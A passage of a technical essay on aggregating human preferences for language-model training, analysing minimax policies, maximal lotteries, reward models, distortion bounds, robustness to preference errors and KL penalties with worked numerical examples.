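| One third | y1, y2, y3, y4 | 33% |
| One third | y2, y3, y4, y1 | 33% |
| One third | y4, y3, y1, y2 | 0% |

The policy gives y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each. It never gives y4, the favourite of a third of raters, even though y3 is nobody's favourite. This is because y3 does as well as y4 against both y1 and y2 and also beats y4 directly, so adding y4 would only make the policy easier to beat. One can defend y3 as a good compromise, since no group ranks it last and two thirds of raters prefer it to y4. But this defence concerns broad acceptability, and the mixture still excludes the third group's first choice.

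### How much probability does each response get?

With three responses in a cycle, the mixture must include all three, and a simple formula gives their probabilities. The *margin* of a comparison is the share of raters who prefer the winning response minus the share who prefer the losing one. Suppose y1 beats y2 by a margin of m₁₂, y2 beats y3 by m₂₃, and y3 beats y1 by m₃₁.

Every response in a minimax mixture must exactly tie with the mixture. None can beat it, and their average result against it, weighted by their own probabilities, is one half, because that is the mixture's result against itself. So none can fall below one half either. Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities, the three ties require

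p₃·m₃₁ = p₂·m₁₂ (against y1)

p₁·m₁₂ = p₃·m₂₃ (against y2)

p₂·m₂₃ = p₁·m₃₁ (against y3)

The solution gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = m₂₃ : m₃₁ : m₁₂.

The mixture can poorly match the sizes of the groups. If the groups in the equal-thirds example keep their rankings but make up 45%, 30% and 25% of raters, then 70% of raters prefer y1 to y2, 75% prefer y2 to y3, and 55% prefer y3 to y1. The margins are 40, 50 and 10 percentage points, so the policy gives y1 50% of the time, y2 10% and y3 40%.

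| Group | Ranking | Gets first choice | Gets second choice | Gets last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of raters | y1, y2, y3 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 30% of raters | y2, y3, y1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 25% of raters | y3, y1, y2 | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The smallest group gets its favourite four times as often as the middle group does, and it gets its last choice only 10% of the time, less often than even the largest group. This is because the policy has to avoid losing to a rival that always gives y1. Against that rival, y2 loses by 40 points and y3 wins by 10, so the mixture needs four times as much y3 as y2.

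If the three groups have shares a, b and c, in the order of the table, and none has a majority, the probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 simplify to 1 − 2c, 1 − 2a and 1 − 2b. The probability of a group's favourite response therefore depends on the size of the group that ranks that response second.

A group can even be worse off after winning people over. Suppose some of the middle group adopt the largest group's ranking, so that the shares become 49%, 26% and 25%. The policy now gives y1 50% of the time, y2 2% and y3 48%. The largest group gets its first choice as often as before, but it gets its last choice 48% of the time instead of 40%.

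The middle group still does better under the mixture than under a policy that maximises a fitted reward. With the original shares and equally frequent comparisons, y1 has the highest average win rate against the other two responses, at 57.5%, so the reward-maximising policy would always give y1, the middle group's last choice. Under the minimax policy, that group gets y1 half the time and its favourite 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that a mixture can preserve something that reward maximisation would remove, but how much it preserves has little to do with how many people want it.

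### Would a different payoff make probabilities match shares?

Shi and colleagues study games whose payoff is Ψ(P(y beats z)), where P is the pooled preference and Ψ is a function that transforms it. In the usual game, Ψ(t) = t.

Some of these changes leave the main features of the policy intact. If Ψ is continuous at one half, the policy provably stays inside the Smith set for all populations without ties exactly when two conditions hold. The payoff for losing a majority must be lower than the payoff for a tie, and the payoffs for winning and losing by the same margin must average to the payoff for a tie. The formula for three-response cycles then still holds, with each margin replaced by the gain over a tie, Ψ(t) − Ψ(1/2).

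In the 45/30/25 example, using the logarithm of the odds, log(t/(1 − t)), gives probabilities of 51.2%, 9.3% and 39.5%, almost the same as before. A payoff that depends only on which side has the majority gives equal thirds. (This function jumps at one half, but Shi and colleagues show that it also keeps the policy inside the Smith set.)

No payoff of this kind can make the mixture match the groups' shares in every population. For the mixture to be 45%, 30% and 25% here, the gain from a 75% majority would have to be 1.5 times the gain from a 55% majority. If the first and third groups swapped sizes, making the shares 25%, 30% and 45%, it would have to be 1.2 times.

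A more basic obstacle is that pooled preferences don't always reveal how many people favour each response. If half of raters rank y1 over y2 over y3 and the other half hold the reverse ranking, every comparison is a tie and y2 is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank y2 over y1 over y3 and the other half rank y3 over y1 over y2, every comparison is still a tie, but y2 is the favourite of half the raters. A method that uses only pooled preferences cannot distinguish these populations.

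Shi and colleagues therefore consider an easier problem. They assume that an ideal policy exists and that comparing two responses reveals the ratio of their probabilities under that policy. This is true under the Bradley-Terry formula if each response's ideal probability is proportional to e^r, where r is its score. If there are only two responses and preferences split 51/49, the ideal policy gives them 51% and 49% of the time. They call reaching this policy *preference matching*.

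Any payoff that always selects a Condorcet winner fails immediately, because Bradley-Terry preferences without ties always have one. A developer would have to give up that property. The theorem shows that doing so is still not enough if the payoff must meet these conditions:

- When both sides give the same response, the payoff is a constant C, which is the same for every target and every number of responses.
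- When they give different responses, the payoff is f(x), where x is the ideal probability of the policy's response divided by that of the rival's. The function f is smooth and is also the same for every target and every number of responses.
- For every target that gives each response a positive probability, the target is the only solution of the game.

No payoff meets all three conditions. The first two reflect what a developer can know. The number of possible responses is enormous and usually unknown, and so is the sum needed to turn ratios into probabilities.

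### Why the theorem holds

Let pᵢ be the ideal probability of response i. The proof starts by showing that, if the target is the only solution, it must earn the same payoff against every rival response j. Otherwise there would be room to adjust the policy slightly without lowering its worst result, and the game would have other solutions. So the quantity

C·pⱼ + Σ pᵢ·f(pᵢ/pⱼ), summed over all i other than j,

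must be the same for every j.

Next, we change the target by moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another, and compare how this affects the quantity for two rivals whose own probabilities stay fixed. The two effects must be equal. In the limit, this gives a differential equation whose smooth solutions have the form f(x) = a·log x + b/x + c.

Putting that form back into the sum leaves a condition that

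−a·log pⱼ + (C − c + (n − 1)b)·pⱼ

is the same for every j, where n is the number of responses. Targets can have any set of unequal probabilities, so a must be zero and c must equal C + (n − 1)b. But C, b and c are not allowed to depend on n, so b must be zero as well, and c must equal C. Every payoff is then C, every policy is a solution, and the target is not the only one. (Shi and colleagues discard the logarithmic term earlier, with a limiting argument that doesn't quite cover it, but the substitution here rules it out.)

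The proof also shows that preference matching becomes possible if the payoff may depend on n. In Shi and colleagues' version, the policy's payoff is n − 1 when it gives the same response as its rival. When it gives y and the rival gives z, its payoff is minus the ratio of z's ideal probability to y's.

With two responses and a 60/40 split, the policy that gives y 60% of the time breaks even against both rivals. Against y, it earns 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1.5 with probability 0.4. Against z, it earns 1 with probability 0.4 and loses two thirds with probability 0.6. If a third response becomes possible, the policy breaks even only if the reward for matching its rival rises from 1 to 2. For a chatbot, that reward would have to equal the number of possible responses minus one. Because this game rewards the policy for matching its rival, the payoff no longer measures whether raters prefer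 the policy's response.

Shi and colleagues do not know whether a continuous but non-smooth function Ψ could achieve preference matching. Their theorem also doesn't cover games with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and they note that earlier work achieved preference matching in reward-based training by changing that penalty.

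## Does winning most comparisons mean serving people well on average?

A comparison records which response a rater prefers, but not by how much. A rater who finds two answers almost equally good gets one vote, and so does a rater who finds one of them useless. Even a policy that does as well as possible on the votes could therefore serve people badly.

To see how, suppose each of the five raters in the colour example assigns every response a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the response is for them.

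| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three majority raters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of the two minority raters | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The minimax policy always gives blue, even though if it switched to red, the three raters who prefer blue would lose only 0.1 points each and the other two would gain 1 point each.

The rankings alone don't show that red is better on average. If the three majority raters valued red at 0.1 instead of 0.9, its average would be 0.46 and blue would be the better choice, although nobody's ranking would have changed.

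### Reasons to count votes anyway

One reason to ignore strength of preference is that utilities must be on a common scale before they can be averaged. The averages above assume that a full point means the same for each of the five people, and no comparison can confirm that.

Another reason is that people can exaggerate. If the developer asks for scores and picks the response with the highest average, the three majority raters could report 0 for red, which would cut its average to 0.40 and get them blue, their favourite. The two minority raters couldn't counter this by exaggerating too, since they already give red the highest possible score and blue the lowest. When everybody exaggerates, averaging scores for two responses gives the same result as a majority vote. This matters more if the raters are users who know that their feedback shapes the model than if they are paid workers with no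 stake in it.

A different defence accepts average utility as the standard and asks how far below the best possible average the minimax policy can fall.

### The worst-case ratio

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer this for a population in which each rater has their own utilities between 0 and 1. A rater picks y over z with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(y) − u(z)))),

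where u is that rater's utility. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to each person separately instead of to the population as a whole. The number β, the *inverse temperature*, is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. At β = 4.6, a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of cases, but picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0.9 in only 61%. So the votes carry some information about strength, because people are less consistent when they care less.

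The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, given unlimited comparisons and the worst-case population. A method with a distortion of 2 might deliver only half the average utility that was possible.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of the minimax policy is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. They also prove that no method can guarantee a lower figure if it sees one comparison per rater. Reward maximisation without a KL penalty has a higher distortion at every β. As β grows, it is at least about β, and it never exceeds the square of the minimax figure. The table gives values from their formulas.

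| β | Rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the minimax policy | Distortion of reward maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues think β = 4.6 is plausible and call 2.34 "quite reasonable" for a worst case. A ratio of 2.34 still allows a policy that delivers 43% of the best possible average.

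### Why the bound holds

The proof is short. Let s be the amount by which a rater's chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 exceeds one half, so s is 0.49 at β = 4.6. If a rater values one response above another by d, their chance of picking it exceeds one half by at least s·d and at most (β/4)·d. The reason is that the Bradley-Terry curve starts with slope β/4 and then flattens. Utilities are never negative and s is never more than β/4, so for any y and z,

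(chance of picking y over z) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·u(y) − s·u(z).

If the rater values y more, this follows from the upper limit after replacing β/4 with s in front of u(z). If they value z more, it follows from the lower limit after replacing s with β/4 in front of u(y). Both replacements can only raise the right-hand side.

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality still holds after averaging over raters and random responses. Let y come from the minimax policy and z from the policy with the highest average utility. The left-hand side becomes the minimax policy's win rate minus one half, which cannot be negative because no policy beats it. So s times the best average is at most β/4 times the minimax policy's average. Dividing the best average by the minimax policy's average gives at most β/(4s), which is another way to write the formula above.

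A reward model has no such direct guarantee against the best policy, because it ranks responses by how well they do against whatever was in the comparison data. Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice to bound the reward model's distortion, so the upper limit is a square.

### Why no method can do better with one vote each

The lower bound comes from a population whose votes contain no information. Suppose β = 4.6 and 2.3% of raters value one response, a, at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group almost always picks a. The large group is close to indifferent and picks the alternative slightly more than 51% of the time. These preferences cancel, so a gets half the votes in every comparison. Votes between any two of the other responses also split evenly.

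With one vote from each rater, the data look like coin flips, and nothing in them distinguishes the special response, a, from the rest. If there are many responses, then for any method there is at least one choice of a for which the method almost always picks a different response. The average utility of a is 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of every other response.

The minimax policy does as well as possible in the worst case, but that is the case critics have in mind, where a few people care a great deal and everyone else hardly cares.

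Collecting more votes from each rater would not improve the guarantee for the minimax policy. If the large group values the other responses at slightly more than 0.01, response a narrowly loses every comparison and the policy never gives it. Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies to any method that gives a response that loses every comparison no more than an equal share of the probability, however many comparisons each rater makes. These methods include both the minimax policy and reward maximisation.

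### With a KL penalty, the gap can widen

When training includes a KL penalty, the fair comparison is with the best policy that is no further from the reference policy than the trained one. Gölz and colleagues prove that the minimax policy's distortion stays the same for any reference policy and any size of penalty. The distortion of reward training can grow exponentially with β.

Their example has three responses, a, b and c. With β at 10, about one rater in 2,200 values b at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, which beats both a and b by a huge margin. Because of its few supporters, b beats c very slightly more often than a does, so the reward model scores b above a.

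This would be harmless if the policy could give c, but the reference policy almost never does, and the penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. The realistic choice is between a and b, and reward training picks b. The average utility of b is about 0.0005, while that of a is 0.1, about 220 times as much. The minimax policy mostly gives a, because about 73% of raters pick it over b.

Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that the example needs comparison data that look very different from the reference policy's own responses, and they leave open how bad reward training can be when the two match. They show that reward training's distortion can be unlimited if the choice of one response in a pair affects the choice of the other. Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 follow-up, cited by Halpern and colleagues, subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. The advantage over reward training is therefore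 better established for worst cases than for ordinary training runs.

### Back to the five raters

The minimax policy picks the worse response in the colour example, which seems to conflict with the theorem. One answer is that the ratio of 0.94 to 0.60 is only 1.57, which a distortion of 2.34 allows. But the theorem's assumptions also change which response the policy picks.

The example assumed that people always vote for the response they value more. At β = 4.6, each of the three majority raters would pick blue over red only 61% of the time, because they value blue only 0.1 more. The two minority raters would pick red 99% of the time. Red would then get about 63% of the votes against blue, and it would also beat green, so the minimax policy would always give red. Blue beats red only if β is above about 16, where each majority rater picks blue more than five times out of six despite that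 small difference.

The guarantee therefore depends on people voting inconsistently when they care little about the difference. As β grows, votes carry less information about how strongly people prefer an option, and the distortion grows, with no upper bound when raters are perfectly consistent. If the three majority raters valued blue at 0.02 and red at 0.01, and the two minority raters still valued red at 1 and blue at 0, the minimax policy would choose blue, with an average value of 0.012, over red, with 0.406.

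Real inconsistency may not have this helpful form. Some of it comes from inattention, and a rater who clicks at random on a tenth of all prompts adds noise unrelated to how much they care. People may also differ in how consistent they are, while the theorem uses the same β for everyone. A careful rater with a mild preference could then look much like a careless one with a strong preference.

### A good average can leave a group with nothing

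Average utility can be as high as possible while a large minority gets no benefit. If raters split 60/40 between two responses, and each values their preferred response at 1 and the other at 0, the minimax policy achieves the highest possible average utility, 0.60. The ratio of the best possible average to the policy's average is then 1, but 40% of the raters get nothing. Gölz and colleagues themselves describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for a population that disagrees.

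Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the problem using a coffee-tasting survey. They treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, generated one comparison per person from them, and trained several methods on the comparisons. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by features such as age, gender and coffee expertise, they computed each method's distortion relative to the best single lottery for that group. Every lottery had to stay within a fixed KL distance of the uniform one.

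The minimax policy had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group fared worst. An untrained policy that served the four coffees at random scored better, at 1.12. Training had raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. A policy that was given each person's group memberships reached 1.08.

Random choice did well partly because none of the coffees was terrible. In a second study, Brodkey and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, play different personas and rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were factually wrong. The worst-group figure was 1.36 for the minimax policy and 1.74 for random choice, so training helped even the worst-off group.

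In the main runs of both studies, simulated raters always chose the option they had rated higher and broke ties at random. The theorem gives no finite bound in that case, so figures of 1.28 and 1.36 suggest that the minimax policy can do much better with some populations than in the worst case. But the studies cover only four coffees and six answers to one question, a model generated the second set of ratings, and Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups because those groups' tastes differed from the average.

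### What a second question would reveal

Someone who cares about groups might prefer a more egalitarian standard than the average. One option is *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's utilities, which favours outcomes that are decent for all. Suppose y gives everyone a utility of 0.6, while z gives half the population 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both average 0.6, but the product for one person from each half is 0.36 under y and 0.27 under z, so Nash welfare ranks y higher.

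One vote per person can't show which response serves people better on average. Half the population prefers z and half prefers y, so the votes split evenly. They would still split evenly if the two responses swapped utilities and z became the one everybody found decent. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that this problem persists even when people's utilities have a simple linear structure. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains a similar example, in which sharply divided types of user produce the same pairwise data as indifferent users.

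A second vote from the same person helps because it shows whether their answers are consistent. Suppose everyone compares the same two responses twice, with independent errors. Indifferent people will give the same answer both times only half the time. People with strong preferences will nearly always repeat their answer, even if the population is evenly split.

Asking each rater the same question twice could even reveal the hidden response, a, in the lower-bound example. Raters would repeat their answer about 51.1% of the time when a was one of the two responses and 50% of the time otherwise. With 20,000 raters per pair, that gap is about three standard errors. But if people remember and repeat their first answer, they all look equally sure. Asking each person about different pairs of responses avoids that problem. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough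 to recover the whole distribution of rater types, under mild conditions on how utilities depend on the features of responses. A developer could then optimise any standard of welfare, including an egalitarian one.

Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also reveal differences that pairwise votes miss. Two populations can each split evenly on every pair even though y2 is nobody's favourite in one and the favourite of half the raters in the other. A best-of-three question distinguishes them. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such questions identify preferences almost completely in one class of models, again under structural conditions. They also point to response times, which can carry information about the strength of preferences that votes leave out.

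Existing datasets often have too few votes per user to measure how strong each user's preferences are. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average. More votes per user would not by themselves improve the minimax policy, because it depends only on pooled preferences. To make use of information about preference strength, a developer would have to choose a different target.

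### A win rate sets no minimum standard

Comparisons also don't measure whether either response is good. In the model of Gölz and colleagues, a vote depends only on the difference between the two responses' utilities. If every response became worse for everyone by the same amount, neither the votes nor the minimax policy would change. Two medical answers might both recommend a dangerous dose, and the better written one would still win. Reward models have the same limitation, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted votes.

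In theory the minimax policy competes against every possible response, so a bad answer can win only if a majority prefers it to each better one. If no possible response is acceptable, no selection method can fix that. But a KL penalty makes it harder for training to shift the policy towards good responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The trained policy can then be merely the best of a set of poor options, and evaluators could not detect this from its win rate.

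A developer could include a refusal among the responses so that raters can show when an answer is worse than none, but the minimax policy would enforce that minimum standard only for majorities. If green in the colour example is a refusal, the two minority raters value it at 0.5 and blue at 0, so for them blue is worse than no answer. When everyone votes for the response they value more, blue still beats the refusal by three votes to two, and the policy gives blue every time.

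## How far does the policy move when the preference model is wrong?

The results so far mostly assume that the pooled preferences are known. In practice, a developer trains the policy against estimates from a preference model, which has itself been trained on a limited number of comparisons. The guarantee that no rival beats the policy holds up well when these estimates are wrong, but even small errors can greatly change which responses users see.

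### The guarantee loses no more than the error

Suppose every estimated preference is within ε of the truth, and write P̂ for the estimates. The developer computes a minimax policy π̂ from P̂, so for any rival π′,

P̂(π̂ beats π′) ≥ 1/2.

This win rate is a weighted average of the estimates for individual pairs of responses. The weights come from the two policies, so they stay the same if we replace each estimate with the true preference. That replacement changes each term by at most ε, and therefore changes the average by at most ε:

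P(π̂ beats π′) ≥ 1/2 − ε.

If every estimate is within two percentage points of the true figure, the policy wins at least 48% of comparisons against any other policy, however many responses there are. No better bound is possible. For example, suppose 52% of raters prefer y to z, but the model's estimate is just under 50%. The computed policy then always gives z and wins only 48% of comparisons against y.

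The proof assumes that the estimates for "y beats z" and "z beats y" add up to one. A preference model's estimates may not, but the developer can fix this by averaging its output over both orders, which doesn't increase the largest error.

### The responses can change completely

The three groups from the cycle examples rank the responses y1, y2, y3; y2, y3, y1; and y3, y1, y2. When majorities form a cycle, the policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The table shows the effect of moving 0.2% of raters from the third group to the first.

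| Group shares | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9%, 30%, 20.1% | 59.8% | 0.2% | 40% |
| 50.1%, 30%, 19.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

No pooled preference moves by more than 0.2 percentage points, but the share of raters who prefer y1 to y3 rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, which makes y1 a Condorcet winner.

A defender of the target can point out that hardly anyone's vote has changed and that little is at stake on average. If the developer used the first policy when the second set of shares was correct, that policy would still win 49.92% of comparisons against a rival that always gives y1. But the groups might disagree that little is at stake, since the middle group ranks y1 last and would now get it every time instead of 60% of the time.

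Sampling error alone could cause this jump. A developer would need about a million independent comparisons of that one pair for 50.1% to be two standard errors above an even split.

Theorists nevertheless list continuity among the virtues of maximal lotteries. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains continuity as the requirement that a change by a small fraction of voters has at most a small effect on the lottery. A tie can have many minimax policies. With shares of exactly 50%, 30% and 20%, a policy is minimax if it never gives y2 and gives y3 between 0% and 40% of the time. The policies on either side of the tie approach opposite ends of this range. Brandl and Brandt treat the rule as returning a whole set of lotteries, and in that sense it is continuous. A trained chatbot, however, has only one policy, so a small change in the shares can still move its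 target from near one end of the range to near the other.

When a population is close to a tie, a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of the tie. Brandl and colleagues call populations with several maximal lotteries negligible, because almost any slight change in preferences leaves only one. They are right about exact ties, but populations close to a tie are not negligible.

The policy moves less when majorities are further from a tie. In the equal-thirds cycle, where each majority is two to one, errors of up to five percentage points leave every response with between 21% and 48% of the probability. If each majority were only 51%, an error of just over one point in a single comparison could give one response all the probability.

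Policies that maximise a fitted reward also jump, but at different points. In the table's example, a reward model fitted to equally frequent comparisons ranks y1 highest under both sets of shares, so its policy doesn't move. Near the equal-thirds cycle, the reward-maximising policy jumps instead, as the example from Munos and colleagues showed.

### A rewording can have the same effect

Suppose 50.1% of raters prefer y to z, so the policy always gives y. Now add y′, a rewording of y. Raters prefer y′ to y by 51% to 49%, but 50.1% prefer z to y′. The three responses form a cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.2 and 2 points. The policy now gives z about 83% of the time and y and y′ about 8% each, so the answer that y and y′ share falls from 100% to 17%.

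This can happen even when the two wordings are almost interchangeable. It takes only 0.2% of raters ranking y above z and z above y′, while everybody else ranks the wordings next to each other. If every rater ranked them next to each other, both would beat z, the policy would always give y′, and the answer would stay the same, which is the protection against duplicates that the axioms guarantee.

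Improving the rewording can make the problem worse. If 60% of raters prefer y′ to y because it reads a little more smoothly, the policy outputs z 98% of the time.

A variant of a response can take probability away from other answers only if it does better than the original against some response and worse against another. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) study lotteries over language models as an alternative to leaderboards. They prove, for a modified kind of lottery, that adding a variant which does no better than the original against any opponent leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged. Their reasoning also works for the minimax policy. Giving the original whenever the policy would have given such a variant never makes the policy worse, so the variant can't take probability away from other answers.

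Reward models have trouble with near-duplicates too. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that fitted Bradley-Terry scores can change substantially when a near-copy joins the set. In this example, though, the reward model does better, because y′ has the highest average win rate and the answer is kept in its new wording. They also describe a repair for reward models that weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closest to it, so that a group of paraphrases counts for about as much as one response. The developer must then decide how to measure the distance between two responses.

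### When getting the majorities right is enough

More reassuringly, Shi and colleagues show that the policy still selects the Condorcet winner, whenever there is one, if the preference model correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in every pair and rates each response as even with itself. This is because the size of the majorities doesn't matter when there is a Condorcet winner.

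The model can therefore make large errors without changing the policy. It could estimate a 90% majority at 55%, or even get every contest between two losing responses wrong. Shi and colleagues conclude that the approach is robust, which is true for lopsided contests. But in a close contest, an error of 0.2 points can reverse the majority, as it did in the table above.

Having more responses also makes it harder to identify the winner of every pair correctly. Suppose a response beats each of 100 rivals by 55% to 45%, and the developer estimates each contest separately from 400 comparisons. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it will show the wrong winner about 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 100 estimates shows the wrong winner is about 90%. A preference model pools information across pairs, which should reduce the errors but also makes it more likely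 that several estimates will be wrong together.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the policy stays inside the Smith set as long as the model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in each pair and its two estimates for each pair add up to one. The probabilities within that set can still be wrong. If the model estimates the three majorities of the equal-thirds cycle at 51%, 51% and 75%, it gets every direction right, but one response gets 93% of the probability instead of a third. The older version of maximal lotteries, which ignores the size of majorities, would avoid this, though it still changes abruptly when the model gets the direction of a majority wrong.

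### What the KL penalty buys and what it costs

The KL penalty removes the jumps. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, bound how far the penalised equilibrium can move when the payoffs are wrong. For a policy that plays against a copy of itself, with win rates as payoffs, their bound implies that errors of at most ε can shift no more than

ε / (2τ)

of the policy's probability from some responses to others.

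The proof shows that errors in the preference model don't compound, even though a change in the policy also changes the opponent it faces. Because the game is zero-sum, the terms that combine the shift in one copy of the policy with the shift in the other cancel. This leaves only the direct effect of the errors, measured against the true equilibrium.

With τ at 0.1, an error of 0.2 points can shift at most one percentage point of probability. If the reference policy gives each response equally often, the trained policy for the groups in the table gives y1 about 58% of the time, y2 22% and y3 20%. Moving 0.2% of raters changes each figure by less than half a point. Game theorists call such a solution a *quantal response equilibrium*, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* notes. It makes better responses more likely but never makes the best one certain.

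The penalty lowers the policy's win rate. A rival that always gives y1 wins about 54% of comparisons against this trained policy. Without the penalty, a policy computed from the wrong shares would lose to the strongest rival by a tenth of a point at most. If the developer's only aim is to avoid losing, the penalty does far more harm than the error it protects against. The penalty makes more sense for a developer who wants behaviour that doesn't change abruptly between training runs.

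It also limits how far training can promote a rare response. Suppose every rater prefers one response to all others, but the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 tries. With τ at 0.1, the trained policy gives it only about 1.5% of the time. With τ at 0.01, the trained policy gives it almost always, but the lower τ also raises the limit on how much probability a 0.2-point error can shift, from one point to ten.

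Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty in reward training is weak, a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability, so minor errors in the reward model can have major effects.

### The wrong raters

More comparisons reduce sampling error, but not the error from asking the wrong people. If a fraction δ of the pool should have been other people, each pooled preference is off by at most δ. The policy's guarantee then falls by at most δ, but its responses can still change abruptly.

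In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, two groups of people compare three models, and every majority within a group is 80%. Most English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3. Most Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1. If 49% of the pool speaks English, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 just under half the probability each. If 51% does, model 1 gets all of it. Khalaf and colleagues stress that the lottery can also shift when no majority changes sides. Raising the share of English speakers from 30% to 40% cuts model 2's probability from 17% to 9%.

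They also divided votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models, by the language of the prompt. With all the votes combined, the maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model did noticeably worse against its rivals in some languages. So a leaderboard built this way, or a chatbot trained this way, depends on which languages the raters use.

Some raters might also join the pool in order to influence the result. Suppose a coordinated group makes up a fraction δ of the pool. The policy wins at least half of all comparisons in the pool, and at best it wins all of those judged by the coordinated group. Among the other raters, it must therefore win at least

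(1/2 − δ) / (1 − δ).

A group making up 5% of raters needs at least 47.4% of the other raters to prefer its response to each alternative, so it can't impose a response when a larger majority of them prefers a particular alternative. It can still decide a close contest between two responses, y and z. If fewer than 52.6% of the other raters prefer y, the group can make the policy always give z.

Ordinary raters can gain by misreporting too. In the colour example, the minority could get its way from a reward model by exaggerating but could not influence the minimax policy. When preferences form a cycle, misreporting can change that policy as well. With shares of 49.9%, 30% and 20.1%, the 30% group gets y1, its last choice, 60% of the time. If half of its members pretend to rank y3 above y2, the probability of y1 falls to 43% and that of y3, their true second choice, rises from 40% to 57%. If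 all of them do it, y3 becomes a Condorcet winner and they never get y1. To do this, they would need to know roughly how everyone else votes. That seems unlikely for paid raters working through unfamiliar prompts, but more plausible for an organised group of users on a question that keeps coming up.

### Biased judges and training for the worst case

When a language model replaces human raters, it can have biases that people don't share, such as favouring long answers. If 53% of people prefer the shorter of two answers but the model's bias lowers that figure to 48%, the policy always gives the longer one. Collecting more ratings from the same model doesn't correct this.

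Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call the general problem "fragile consensus", where a policy relies on majorities too slim to distinguish from noise. They propose training the policy to maximise its worst win rate over all preferences within a set distance of the estimates. An adversary in the game picks both the rival and the preferences.

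The first test used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. The majority preferences among the responses formed a cycle, with one majority between 51.5% and 54% and the other two between 75% and 90%. When the errors were the size the robust policy was trained for, it had a better worst-case payoff than ordinary Nash training on all 60 prompts. At the middle setting, it closed 96% of the gap to the best possible policy.

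That setting allows errors large enough to turn an even split into roughly 80 to 20. When Ahmed and colleagues trained for even larger errors and then tested with much smaller ones, the robust policy did worse than the ordinary one on every prompt. A developer who overestimates the errors therefore loses performance by guarding against errors that don't occur.

Another test simulated three groups of raters, who wanted detailed, concise or balanced continuations of film reviews, and varied the size of each group. In every reported setting, the robust policy beat or tied the ordinary one under at least 77% of the mixtures of these groups. The typical advantage could still be small, because this percentage doesn't measure the size of the difference.

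Ahmed and colleagues also trained summarisation models with one automated judge and compared the results using three others. Those three preferred the robust model's summaries 58% to 73% of the time in five of six comparisons, and the sixth was close to even. This is some evidence that hedging against one judge's errors also improves results under judges that don't share those errors. But all the judges were models, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the same summaries. Ahmed and colleagues say none of their experiments verifies the theoretical guarantee.

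### Comparisons that nobody made

The guarantee of 1/2 − ε assumes that the preference model is accurate for every pair of responses, including pairs that no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues point out that the data cover only a sparse set of comparisons, so the model has to generalise to new responses, prompts and people.

Missing comparisons cause a well-known problem in reward training called *overoptimisation*. The reward model is accurate for responses like those in its data, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses whose scores are too high. The scores keep rising while the responses get worse.

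Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption. On a summarisation task, the DPO model's win rate against a baseline fell from 56% after one pass through the data to 38% after four. With a penalty one tenth as strong, it fell from 15% to 0.5%.

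Their remedy adds a *chi-squared* penalty. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its reference probability. The chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself, so it penalises responses that were rare in the data much more heavily. With the weaker setting, their method's win rate stayed between 51% and 53%. They also prove that the data for reward training only need to cover the policy the developer hopes to match, if the Bradley-Terry formula holds.

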